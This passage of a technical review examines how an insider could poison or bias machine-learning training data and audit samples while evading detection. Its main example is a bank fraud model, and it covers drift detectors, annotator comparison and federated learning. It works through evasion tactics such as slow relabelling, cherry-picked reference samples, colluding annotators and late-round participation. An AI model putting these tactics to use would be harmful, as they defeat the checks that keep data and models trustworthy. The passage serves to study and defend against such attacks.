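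Small samples explain much of this success. Income alone decides approval within each group, so if a sample has a 60% approval rate in the first group, 40% of that group must have incomes below 0.3, compared with a true share of 30%. The KS gap is therefore at least 0.1, whichever people the lender chooses. With about 100 people per group in each sample, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the gap is at least about 0.19. With 1,000, a gap of 0.06 is enough, so the test would usually detect the bias.

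The lender has more freedom if chance also affects decisions, because people with the same income can then have different outcomes, and the lender can choose between them without changing the incomes in the data. In this version, almost any approval rate between 25% and 95% passed the tests. Fraud data resemble this case because payments with the same description can be fraudulent or legitimate.

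The COMPAS experiment used risk scores that rate Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants. The imaginary company published 2,000 of 4,000 records, and the detector had 1,278 others. Fukuchi and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the two sets because they found two-sample tests on many features at once too weak. When the company aimed for a 60% rate of medium or high scores in both groups, the stealthily biased samples were no further from the detector's records than random samples. Case-control samples were further away.

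For Adult, the company published 2,000 of a classifier's 20,000 decisions about who had a high income, and the paper again reports clear success. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) reran the original code with newer software libraries and got a more mixed result.

| Published sample | Difference between the sexes in positive decisions | Distance from reference, everyone | Distance, one sex | Distance, other sex |
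|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.182 | 22.16 | 25.65 | 35.04 |
| Case-control | 0.024 | 23.20 | 23.32 | 37.85 |
| Stealthily biased | 0.071 | 24.14 | 25.16 | 35.50 |

The stealthily biased sample removed less of the unfairness than the crude one and was further from the reference overall. In the original run, however, the stealthy sample was closer overall, at 23.64 against 23.91, so neither method is clearly better on this measure. The stealthy method did better within each sex, where its distances stayed close to those of a random sample.

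### Stronger audits of chosen samples

Lafargue and colleagues then gave the detector far more information. Their detector is a supervisory authority that holds the full dataset, including the decisions, and runs seven tests on the published sample. They measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of positive decisions in the group with the lower rate divided by the rate in the other group. Regulators often want this ratio to be at least 0.8, and in the Adult data it was 0.30.

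Lafargue and colleagues drew 10,000 stealthily biased samples, half with 500 records and half with 1,000. Only five passed all seven tests. All five had 500 records, and the highest ratio among them was 0.47. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because the older method was not designed to trade some fairness for a lower risk of detection. Their strongest method replaces records with similar real ones, choosing the swaps that improve the ratio most relative to the distance moved. It reached 0.54 with 500 records and 0.42 with 1,000, both well short of 0.8.

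The method was much more successful when positive cases were rare. In a generated dataset of bank account fraud, about 1% of cases were positive and the original ratio was 0.35. The method produced undetected samples of 2,000 records with a ratio of 1, which is perfect parity, but with 4,000 records the highest undetected ratio was 0.80. A sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 positive cases, so a few swaps change the ratio a lot while barely changing the overall distribution.

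A dishonest company could also change its answers to an auditor, as the bank's insider changes labels. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies a platform that flips as few answers as possible until it appears fair. The auditor can detect this only if the altered answers are implausible given what the auditor already knew.

These audit experiments did not train a model on the biased samples, so applying them to training data is an inference. An insider who deletes 508 frauds also has a different task from a company that publishes a small sample. To keep the overall mix of payments as close as possible to the original, the insider would delete frauds that resemble legitimate payments, because similar records would remain. The remaining frauds would then be unusually obvious, and comparing them alone with trusted older frauds could reveal the deletion. An insider who wants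 to imitate an honest decline does not need optimisation, because deleting frauds at random has exactly the same effect. The stealthy method would be more useful for hiding the removal of a particular kind of fraud.

### The value and size of a trusted reference sample

What an investigator can learn from a trusted reference sample depends on when it was collected. The table shows what each check would find at the bank if there were enough data.

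| Check | Fraud declines | Random deletion | Random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class counts against an older batch | Change | Change | Change |
| Features against an older batch | Change | Change | No change |
| Label-error finder | No new suspects | No new suspects | New suspects |
| Fraud share in a trusted sample of the new payments | 1.5% | 2% | 2% |

Only the last check distinguishes an honest decline from a deletion. Someone must take the sample from the incoming payments before the insider can access them, and reviewers outside the insider's control must label it.

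An investigator who compares only the fraud shares needs a large sample. With a 5% false alarm rate, they would need about 5,000 payments, about 100 of them frauds, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true share of 2% from the recorded 1.5%. If the insider had altered only 100 frauds, making the recorded share 1.9%, they would need about 150,000 payments, which is more than the whole batch.

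Matching individual payments is much more efficient. A random sample of 2,000 new payments contains about 40 frauds. If the insider deleted or relabelled a quarter of all frauds, about ten of the 40 will be missing from the training data or have a different label there. If the insider altered only 5%, the sample still has an 87% chance of including at least one altered fraud. Somebody can investigate each mismatch, though it may turn out to be an honest correction.

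Existing defences were mostly designed for datasets with balanced classes. According to Han and colleagues, several assume access to 100 or 1,000 clean records, and one, De-Pois, assumes access to clean records amounting to a fifth of the training data. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 contains two frauds on average and has a 13% chance of containing none, while a sample of 1,000 contains about 20. Twenty frauds are too few to measure a detection rate well. If the true rate is 90%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 140 frauds, or roughly 7,000 randomly chosen payments.

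Deliberately including more frauds reduces the cost, and balancing the classes can also reduce the number of clean examples removed by mistake. When Han and colleagues chose their clean images without regard to class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 180 to 220 when every class was equally represented. But an investigator has to find the extra frauds through another source, such as customer complaints, because searching for the label "fraud" will find only those that the insider left alone.

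### When the insider helps to choose the sample

Earlier experiments by Zeng and colleagues put bad records into the reference sample. An insider can also bias the sample using only genuine, correctly labelled records. A random sample of 1,000 payments with 2% fraud contains 20 frauds on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If an insider draws 20 such samples and submits the one with the fewest frauds, it will typically contain about 12, or 1.2%. Compared with this sample, the recorded fraud share of 1.5% would look, if anything, too high. With samples of 10,000 payments, the same selection typically lowers the share only to about 1.7%.

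Lafargue and colleagues similarly let their dishonest company draw samples repeatedly until one passed. They recommend that auditors not let the company choose the sample freely, keep the ability to request more data, and demand large samples, which they consider the most effective safeguard. Larger samples helped with both face photographs and tables of records.

Keeping the choice of records secret also matters. Han and colleagues argue that SAGE would be hard to evade, but they assume that the attacker does not know which records the expert will verify, and they make no claim about an attacker who does. They also did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean records is poisoned. At the bank, someone outside the insider's team could draw the sample at random once the batch is final, and keep the list of selected payments from everyone who can edit the data.

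## Experiments on drift detectors under attack

Payments arrive at a bank all day, and analysts label some of them days or weeks later, so the team must repeatedly decide whether its model is out of date. A drift detector automates that decision by comparing recent records with older ones and triggering retraining if they differ enough. An insider who can alter the records can try to set the detector off or stop it from going off.

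### Two windows and two alarm levels

A common type of drift detector compares a window of older records with a window of recent ones. It computes a statistic for each window, often the classifier's error rate, and tests whether chance could explain the difference. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two alarm levels. At the warning level, the system starts storing recent records and training a new classifier on them in the background. At the drift level, the new classifier replaces the old one.

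The bank's trusted classifier catches 90% of frauds and has a 1% false positive rate. In the earlier batch of 100,000 payments, it misses 200 frauds and raises 980 false alarms, an error rate of 1.18%. After the insider relabels 500 frauds at random as legitimate, the detector counts only 150 missed frauds, but it also counts as errors the 450 relabelled frauds that the classifier still catches, so the measured error rate rises to 1.58%.

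With n payments in each window, error rates e₁ and e₂, and an average error rate e, a standard test for equal proportions computes

z = (|e₂ − e₁| − 1/n) / √(2e(1 − e)/n)

The table uses a warning level of 5% probability and a drift level of 0.3%. Both are among the settings Korycki and Krawczyk tried for one detector.

| Payments per window | Errors, old and new | z | Probability if nothing changed | Signal |
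|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 and 16 | 0.57 | 57% | None |
| 10,000 | 118 and 158 | 2.36 | 1.8% | Warning |
| 20,000 | 236 and 316 | 3.39 | 0.07% | Drift |

Random deletion and an honest decline in fraud both leave the error rate at about 1.14%, so this detector would flag neither.

The insider may want the retraining that a drift signal triggers. If the relabelled frauds share a pattern, the replacement model will learn to classify that pattern as legitimate. Its measured error rate will then fall, and the alarm will stop.

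### Sequential tests for a change in class shares

Repeating a window test produces false alarms. At the 0.3% level, a thousand tests on an unchanged stream will raise about three. Sequential change detection limits how often false alarms occur and, within that limit, tries to detect a real change as soon as possible. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, apply it to class shares, using a dengue outbreak as their example.

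Their method needs only the descriptions of new records. For the bank, let s(x) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that payment x is fraudulent, π₀ the old fraud share and π₁ the suspected new one. Under label shift, payment x is more or less likely after the change than before it by the factor

λ(x) = (π₁/π₀ − (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)) s(x) + (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)

For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, this is 1.0051 − 0.2551 s(x). A payment that is certainly legitimate gives 1.0051, and a certain fraud gives 0.75. The CUSUM procedure, short for cumulative sum, multiplies these factors together as payments arrive:

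R_t = max(1, R_{t−1}) λ(x_t)

The detector raises an alarm when R passes a threshold. While fraud stays at 2%, the frauds repeatedly lower R. When frauds become rarer, the many small increases outweigh these decreases, and R rises.

Suppose the bank has a perfect classifier and accepts one false alarm per million payments. By a standard approximation, CUSUM would detect the fall to 1.5% after about 8,000 payments on average. Detecting a fall to 1.95% would take more than 200,000 payments, or two batches. Detection would be slower in both cases with a real classifier.

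Evans and G'Sell prove that their procedure is close to the best possible in the long run if the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough. If the new class share is unknown, they average over a range of possible values. They report better results than existing methods in simulations and on real dengue data. But like other tests that use only the features, the procedure would miss relabelling and could not distinguish random deletion from an honest decline.

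### Isolated false records and false concepts

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, noted that most drift methods assume drift is benign and that updating the model will fix it. They studied attackers who probe a deployed classifier and then send it inputs designed to evade it. Korycki and Krawczyk studied poisoned training data and proposed the first taxonomy of poisoning attacks on data streams.

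In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts isolated corrupted records, such as real payments with flipped labels. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that this will not cause a false drift signal but can slow or exaggerate the model's response to a real change. In concept-based poisoning, the false records are consistent with each other and form a believable pattern, as when an insider relabels every fraud from one kind of shop. This can trigger retraining when nothing has changed, or cancel the response to a real change. Either attack can also waste the labelling budget, since experts spend time on the false records even when they recognise them.

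Korycki and Krawczyk say that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from adversarial drift because they measure how much two distributions differ without examining the content of the new records. Examining the content helps only if it differs between the two kinds of drift, so it does not help against random deletion.

Their own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the stream. It works in three steps:

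1. The network compresses each record and its label, then reconstructs them. The reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar the record is.
2. The detector averages this error over small batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a trend line to the averages.
3. A statistical test checks whether the trend at one batch helps to predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

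Two additions protect the network from poisoned data. One reduces the influence of extreme records on its training. The other models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

### Results on twelve streams

Korycki and Krawczyk compared this detector with five existing ones on six artificial and six real data streams. The streams had 1 million to 9.6 million records, and the real ones included data on network attacks and particle physics. Every detector controlled the same kind of decision tree. In one experiment, they flipped 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the labels at random. In another, they inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 false concepts of 250 records each, which came to at most 2.5% of a stream.

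With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell under every detector but remained acceptable. When more labels were flipped, the five existing detectors began to fail, and in many cases the tree did little better than guessing. Under the new detector, accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream, even with 25% of labels flipped. The false concepts did more harm with far fewer records. With enough of them, the trees under all five existing detectors did worse than guessing.

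Korycki and Krawczyk combine the five levels into a score called relative loss of robustness, but its definition does not match their results. They define it as the fraction of accuracy lost to the attack, yet rank higher scores as better. The printed formula also divides by the number of levels twice, so with equal weights no score could exceed 0.2, but the reported scores reach 0.95. The reported scores are probably the fraction of accuracy the model kept. The table gives their averages over the twelve streams for the new detector and the best-ranked existing detector, which uses a Wilcoxon rank-sum test.

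| Attack | Labels available | Best existing detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | All | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | All | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Random flips | 5–30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Most of the advantage comes from the two protective additions. Against false concepts, the basic network scored 0.35, averaged over full and partial labelling. Limiting extreme records alone raised this to 0.48, the noise model alone to 0.60, and both together to 0.70.

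These results show that the tree stayed more accurate, which is useful, but they do not directly test whether the detector distinguished attacks from honest drift. That test would require counts of the real and false changes each detector flagged, which Korycki and Krawczyk did not report. Their attacks also did not adapt to the detector, since they flipped labels at random and took the false concepts from standard data generators.

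### Would a patient insider stay small and periodic?

Korycki and Krawczyk's method relies on their expectation that real drift will become more and more present as the stream continues, while attacks "may have a periodic nature" and usually make up a small portion of the records. They consider equal proportions of valid and adversarial records highly unlikely.

The bank's insider would satisfy part of this assumption and still do harm. Relabelling 500 payments changes a quarter of the frauds but only 0.5% of the batch, which is a tenth of the lowest level in the flipping experiment. A limit on the malicious share of all records therefore does little to protect a rare class.

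The insider has no reason to attack periodically. Someone who relabels a few more frauds in every batch produces a change that grows steadily, as Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to do. They compare their attacker to an insider whose poison avoids early detection and does damage over time, and such an attacker seems unlikely to keep to the periodic attacks they assume.

Honest drift can also be small and periodic. For example, a type of fraud that returns for a few weeks every December would fit the description of an attack. A new type of fraud starts with a handful of records unlike the rest of their class, so a method that reduces the influence of unusual records may be slow to learn it. Korycki and Krawczyk leave the combination of adversarial drift and changing class imbalance to future work.

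### When the detector chooses what people review

Some drift detectors score individual records. Security teams can use these scores to select unusual software for analysts to examine, then retrain their malware classifier on that software. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked the classifier and the detector together, which they believe nobody had done before for malware.

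The experiments used two datasets, Bodmas for Windows programs and Androzoo for Android apps. In this set-up, the detector ranks files from a later month (6,212 in Bodmas, 4,103 in Androzoo) by how far they have drifted from the training data. Analysts examine the top 500 and block any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file harmless and the file stays out of the top 500.

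The researchers tested two detectors. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. It is also trained to keep files of the same class close together. If d is a file's distance from the centre of a class, m the median distance for training files in that class and b a constant, the file's score for the class is

|d − m| / (b m)

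A file that scores high for every class has drifted. The other detector, Transcendent, draws a boundary between harmless and malicious files. It calculates the fraction of training files in the predicted class that lie no further from the boundary than the new file, then multiplies this fraction by a measure of how badly the new file fits the other class. A low result means the new file has drifted.

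The attacker knows 10% of the training files, uses them to build substitute models, and uses those models to design a single set of changes that can be made to any malicious file. The changes can only add things, such as unused space, because removing parts might break the program. The evasion attack applies these changes to malware. The poisoning attack also applies them to harmless files that enter the training set with the correct label, so that the retrained model associates the changes with harmless software.

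The table shows the share of malicious files that the classifier marked as harmless when it ran without a drift detector. Each range covers three kinds of substitute model.

| Attack | Smallest changes | Largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, Bodmas | 78–79% | 96–100% |
| Evasion, Androzoo | 71–72% | 95–99% |
| Poisoning with 1,000 files, Bodmas | 74–86% | 91–100% |
| Poisoning with 4,000 files, Androzoo | 87–88% | Almost 100% |

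Adding a detector changed which attacks worked best. Against CADE, larger changes could lower the combined success rate. They made the classifier more likely to judge a file harmless, but they also gave the file extreme features that CADE had never seen, moving it away from the centre of the harmless class. Transcendent was easier to fool with large changes designed against a substitute classifier. It measures distance from the boundary, so a file far from the boundary can look like a typical harmless file even if it is also far from the harmless centre.

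More poison could also reduce the combined success rate. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that the autoencoder must tell the poisoned files apart to reconstruct them, and has too little room to do so near the centre of the harmless files. In one Bodmas test, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance of the attacker's malware from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. But with a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly for all three substitute models, so this protection seems to depend on the autoencoder's size.

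The experiment also simplifies retraining. The attacker supplied every file that the researchers added to the training set, whereas a real update would include many files from honest contributors.

### If the attacker can set labels

This attacker cannot change a label, because the defender checks every added file and labels it correctly. An insider who does the checking has a much easier task. Selection by the detector then helps the attack, because the insider can mark a malicious file harmless, which lets the file through and may also put it in the next training set with the wrong label.

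A detector that sends the most unusual records to people to label therefore gives those people disproportionate influence over the model. At the bank, the labels on a few hundred unusual payments could determine what the next model learns about new kinds of fraud. Having a second person label a random sample of those payments would reduce this risk.

An insider who isn't on the review team could exploit the 500-file review limit by adding 500 strange but harmless files, which would fill the top of the ranking and push other files below the cutoff. Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test this attack, but it follows from reviewing a fixed number of files. A sudden rise in the scores of the selected files would expose it.

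### Slow poisoning

An attacker can also avoid a drift alarm by changing the data slowly. If a system accepts a small change and retrains on it, the next change starts from a new baseline. Researchers call this boiling the frog, after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water gradually heating. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, applied the idea to systems that assign coordinates to computers on a network.

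Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured in *ANTIDOTE* how attacks affected a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic varies most. It treated variation in those directions as normal and raised an alarm when there was too much variation outside them. Each week it retrained on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged.

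An attacker who planned to flood one route through the network first sent useless traffic, or chaff, along it to make its volume more variable. PCA then included this variation in its model of normal traffic, so the later flood was less likely to cause an alarm. One week of chaff that increased average traffic by 10% raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%. Letting the model use more directions did not help, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

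In the slow version, the attacker added chaff to increase traffic on the route by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks, and at 15% it missed more than 70%. At the three slower rates, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15%, it rejected far more at first, but the rejection rate fell to the same level after a month because the chaff it had accepted had changed the model.

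Growth of 5% a week for three weeks compounds to about 16%. A one-week attack needed an increase of about 18% to reach the same 50%, so the slow attack ended up adding almost as much traffic. Its advantage was that each step was small. The comparison is rough because the one-week test used real traffic and the slow test used simulated traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the weeks because their six months of real data drifted too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. They describe the stable simulation as an easy case for the detector, and note that a learner cannot distinguish benign drift from poisoning when conditions change.

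### Slow relabelling at the bank

The network attacker added traffic, but an insider can use the same strategy on class shares. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 real frauds in every batch of 100,000 payments. The insider relabels 60 of them in the first altered batch, 120 in the second and so on. The table shows the expected number of labelled frauds and the fall, measured in standard errors, allowing for chance in both batches.

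| Altered batch | Labelled frauds | Fall from previous batch | Fall from original batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,940 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1,820 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 1,640 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 1,520 | 1.1 | 8.2 |

A monitor that compares each batch with the previous one, with an alarm threshold of three standard errors, has only about a 2% chance of detecting each step. If it compared each batch with the original instead, it would usually detect the fall by the third or fourth altered batch.

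CUSUM would also add up the evidence from small steps if the insider deleted frauds instead of relabelling them, as long as the bank kept its reference fraud share fixed at the old value of 2%. If the bank updated that share after every batch, each update would erase most of the evidence.

### Fixing the baseline to a date

A baseline can also resist slow change if it keeps old data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies detectors that accept anything within a fixed distance of the average of past data. Suppose such a detector starts with n records and never discards any. If an attacker places each new record at the edge of the accepted region, a distance r from the current average, the first one moves the average by r/(n + 1) and each later one moves it less. Moving the average by a total distance D takes about n(e^(D/r) − 1) records, which for D = 3r is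 about 19 times the original data.

If the detector keeps only the latest n records, the same attack needs fewer than 2n records, because the honest records that keep the average from moving are soon discarded. Both figures assume that the attacker supplies every new record. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* also considers attackers who control only part of the traffic and must keep false alarms below a limit, since too many would draw attention.

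Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a different defence, a version of PCA that measures variation with medians so that a few extreme values have little influence. They report that poisoning barely affected the resulting model. This makes each retraining harder to manipulate, but the baseline still moves every week. Medians also offer little protection against an insider who can alter most of the records in a small class.

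*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) comes closest to testing a fixed reference. It tested attacks on an autoencoder that retrains as new signals arrive, using poison that shifted step by step from a normal signal to the attack signal. On an artificial sine wave, small attacks succeeded, but larger ones always caused an alarm, either on the poison itself or on a clean validation sample. At one position on the wave, neither of the two poisoning methods worked for any attack of significant size. A model that has learned to accept the attack may start to reject the old normal data, and a fixed clean sample can reveal this.

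Practical advice sometimes relies too heavily on limiting the speed of change. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* states that drift detection prevents boiling-frog attacks, and suggests alerts when key features change by more than a set amount, such as 20%. The traffic attack that raised missed attacks to 50% added only about 16% over three weeks, so it would have stayed below that limit even when compared with the original baseline. Abstractions Lab also recommends freezing updates when drift looks anomalous and having an analyst approve large baseline changes. Requiring approval could stop an outsider, but the bank's insider might be the analyst who approves the changes.

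A fixed baseline has to be inaccessible to the insider, and it becomes less useful as honest changes accumulate. If real fraud fell by 60 cases in every batch, comparing each batch with the original would raise the same alarm, at the same point, as it does for the slow relabelling.

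## Experiments on comparing annotators and data contributors

When several people or organisations supply the data, an investigator can compare each contributor with the others. This needs no trusted reference sample, but most contributors must be honest and deal with similar cases. Researchers have studied such comparisons where several annotators label some of the same records, and in federated learning, where organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. There, the investigator sees only how each organisation's data change the model.

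### Estimating each analyst's errors

Unlike label-error finders, which pick out suspicious records, the Dawid-Skene model can pick out suspicious annotators. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from several recorded versions. The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they assign each label to each true class. With two classes, two numbers describe each analyst's matrix, the share of frauds they label as fraud and the share of legitimate payments they label as fraud.

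Suppose analysts A, B and C all label the same 1,000 disputed payments, of which 400 are frauds. Each of them recognises 90% of frauds and mistakes 5% of legitimate payments for fraud. But C is the insider and puts a "legitimate" label on a third of the frauds they recognise, so only 60% of frauds get a fraud label from C. The investigator sees only the labels.

| A | B | C | Payments | Chance of fraud after one update |
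|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Fraud | Fraud | 194 | 99.9% |
| Fraud | Fraud | Legitimate | 131 | 98% |
| Fraud | Legitimate | Fraud | 23 | 89% |
| Legitimate | Fraud | Fraud | 23 | 89% |
| Fraud | Legitimate | Legitimate | 42 | 17% |
| Legitimate | Fraud | Legitimate | 42 | 17% |
| Legitimate | Legitimate | Fraud | 29 | 4% |
| Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate | 516 | 0.1% |

The estimation alternates between labels and error rates:

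1. Treat the majority label as the truth for now. This gives 371 frauds and 629 legitimate payments.
2. Compute each analyst's error rates against those labels. A and B each called 23 of the 371 frauds legitimate, or 6%. C did so for 131, or 35%.
3. Use the error rates to work out how likely each payment is to be fraud, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities until the numbers settle.

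For a payment that only A labelled as fraud, the weight for fraud is the fraud share times the chance of each analyst's label if the payment is a fraud, or 0.371 × 0.938 × 0.062 × 0.353 = 0.0076. The same calculation for a legitimate payment gives 0.629 × 0.067 × 0.933 × 0.954 = 0.0375. The chance of fraud is therefore 0.0076 / (0.0076 + 0.0375) = 17%, compared with zero under the majority vote. After enough rounds, the estimates settle at a fraud share of 40%, with A and B missing 10% of frauds and C missing 40%.

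Chance cannot explain a gap of 30 percentage points across 400 frauds. C does not look careless either, because a careless analyst would also label too many legitimate payments as fraud, and C does so 5% of the time, the same as everyone else. An analyst who demanded more proof would mislabel fewer legitimate payments. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, someone as skilled as A but strict enough to miss 40% of frauds would mislabel about 2 of the 600 legitimate payments, compared with C's 30. But an honest analyst with a blind spot for one kind of fraud would produce exactly C's numbers, so the investigator's next step would be to read the 131 payments on which A and B disagreed with C.

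The estimates become unreliable when each person has labelled few records, and *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) lists overfitting as a drawback of the model. For example, an honest analyst who misses 10% of frauds on average and sees only ten of them has a 7% chance of missing three or more. In a team of 30 such analysts, about two would look suspicious by chance.

### Collusion, single labels and unusual cases

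*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the model's assumptions: annotators behave consistently, they make errors independently of each other, and their response to an item depends only on its true label. An insider can violate all of these.

Collusion does the most damage. Suppose B joins C, and both mark the same third of the frauds as legitimate. The model can then fit the counts perfectly by estimating that 25% of payments are fraud, that B and C correctly label 93% of frauds, and that A wrongly labels 22% of legitimate payments as fraud. An investigator who relied on these estimates would suspect A, the only honest analyst.

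An insider can also relabel in short bursts. If C relabels in only one week out of ten, C's overall miss rate is 13%, close to the honest 10%. Estimating the rates week by week would reveal the burst, but each estimate would use only a tenth of the data.

Having three people label every payment is expensive, so in practice most records may have only one label. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes a version of the model in which each annotator sees only some items, but the payments that C alone labels still contribute nothing to the estimate of C's errors. If a random sample of C's cases also goes to colleagues, the error rates in the sample should hold for the rest, provided C can't tell which cases were sampled. Otherwise, C will label those cases honestly.

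Random assignment helps even when analysts label different cases. If the bank gave A and C 1,000 different cases each, chosen at random from the same pool, A would label about 39% of them as fraud and C about 27%, a difference of nearly six standard errors. Few teams assign work this way, because it makes sense to send difficult cases to specialists. Suppose C handles disputes in which the thief is a relative of the customer, and any analyst would miss 40% of those frauds. An honest C would then have the same error rate as the insider, and the bank could clear C only by comparing C's labels with a colleague's labels for the same disputes.

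### Why different sites send similar updates

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to every site, such as a hospital. Each site trains the model on its own records and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's weights. The server averages the updates and starts another round. Because the records never leave the site, the server can't count labels, inspect images or compare files with an old copy.

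Suppose the current model gives a 60% chance of pneumonia to X-rays with a certain kind of shadow, and three hospitals each have 100 such X-rays. At the first, a typical hospital, 60 are labelled "pneumonia", so its update doesn't change the prediction. The second serves a mining town where many shadows are old scars from dust, and only 30 of its X-rays have the label. Its update is proportional to 30 − 60 = −30, which lowers the prediction. At the third, 60 patients have pneumonia, but an insider has relabelled 30 of them as healthy, so its update is also proportional to −30. If the model is a linear classifier that uses only the shadow, the server receives the same update from the second and third hospitals.

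The size of an update isn't a reliable sign of an attack either. *FUSE* (2026) deals with a form of federated learning that aims for fairness by giving more weight to sites where the model performs poorly. Honest sites with high error therefore send larger updates, and the server cannot tell them from attackers by size alone.

### Early label-flipping experiments

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 among 50 participants, five of whom took part in each training round. Malicious participants relabelled all their dog images as cats. The share of test dogs classified correctly fell by 7.9 percentage points when 10% of participants were malicious, and by 25.4 points when 20% were. At 40%, the model classified no dogs correctly, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Misclassifying every dog should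 have lowered overall accuracy by about 6.9 points, so accuracy on other classes must have improved, perhaps because a model that never predicts "dog" classifies more cats correctly.

The damage depended heavily on whether attackers took part in the last few rounds. When they stopped after round 75 of 200, the model usually recovered completely. When at least one attacker took part in the final round, the share of the attacked class that the model recognised was 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. An insider who could influence the schedule would therefore want their site to take part late.

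As a defence, Tolpegin and colleagues took the part of each update that concerns the attacked class, reduced it to two numbers with principal component analysis, and plotted it. Malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters, even when only 2% of participants were malicious. But every participant had a random sample of the same data, so honest updates resembled each other. The plots don't show where updates from a site with an unusual class mix would fall.

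*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) tested an attack on ten honest participants with very different data, each holding MNIST images of only one digit. The attacker joined under false identities, known as sybils, with images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one sybil, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, this rose to 96.2%, because the sybils outnumbered the only honest participant that had any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

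The FoolsGold defence adds up each participant's updates over time, measures the angle between the totals, and reduces the influence of participants whose totals point in nearly the same direction. Against five sybils, it kept the attack success rate below 1% for every mix of shared and separate data tested on digits and faces. It was weakest against a lone attacker, such as an insider at one hospital, because there are no other attackers with similar updates. In a test on network intrusions with one attacker, FoolsGold also penalised an honest participant whose updates resembled the attacker's.

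FoolsGold tolerates sites with unusual data. Fung and colleagues compared it with Multi-Krum, which discards the updates furthest from their neighbours, and found that Multi-Krum removed honest participants whose data differed from the others'.

### Robust averaging with no attacker

Multi-Krum is one of a family of rules designed to replace the plain average with a result that a few bad updates can't distort. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. Other rules take a median, either weight by weight or of the updates as a whole (the geometric median). Centred clipping averages the updates after moving any that lie too far from a reference point closer to it. Researchers in this area call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything.

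Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that some of these rules fail even when every site is honest. For example, if an odd number of sites split as evenly as possible between the values +1 and −1, the average is about 0 but the median is +1 or −1. They then trained a digit classifier on 20 honest sites, sorting the data so that sites held different digits and making each digit rarer than the one before. In a separate test with equally common digits, 5 of 25 sites were attackers that copied the updates of one honest site. Their remedy, bucketing, averages updates in random pairs before applying the rule. The table gives test accuracy.

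| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, with bucketing | Copying attack | Copying attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each weight | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

In the first test, accuracy below 90% meant that the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. The defence had removed the minority classes even though no attacker was present.

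The copying attack is a federated version of selective sampling. Every update the attackers send is genuine, but together the updates give one site's data six times its proper weight. No filter can identify the copies by their content, although a rule like FoolsGold might detect that the updates from six sites are too similar.

Bucketing helped in these tests, but *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that it isn't guaranteed to make the updates more alike in every round. In the worst case, each attacker lands in a different pair, which doubles the malicious share.

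### How often defences exclude honest sites

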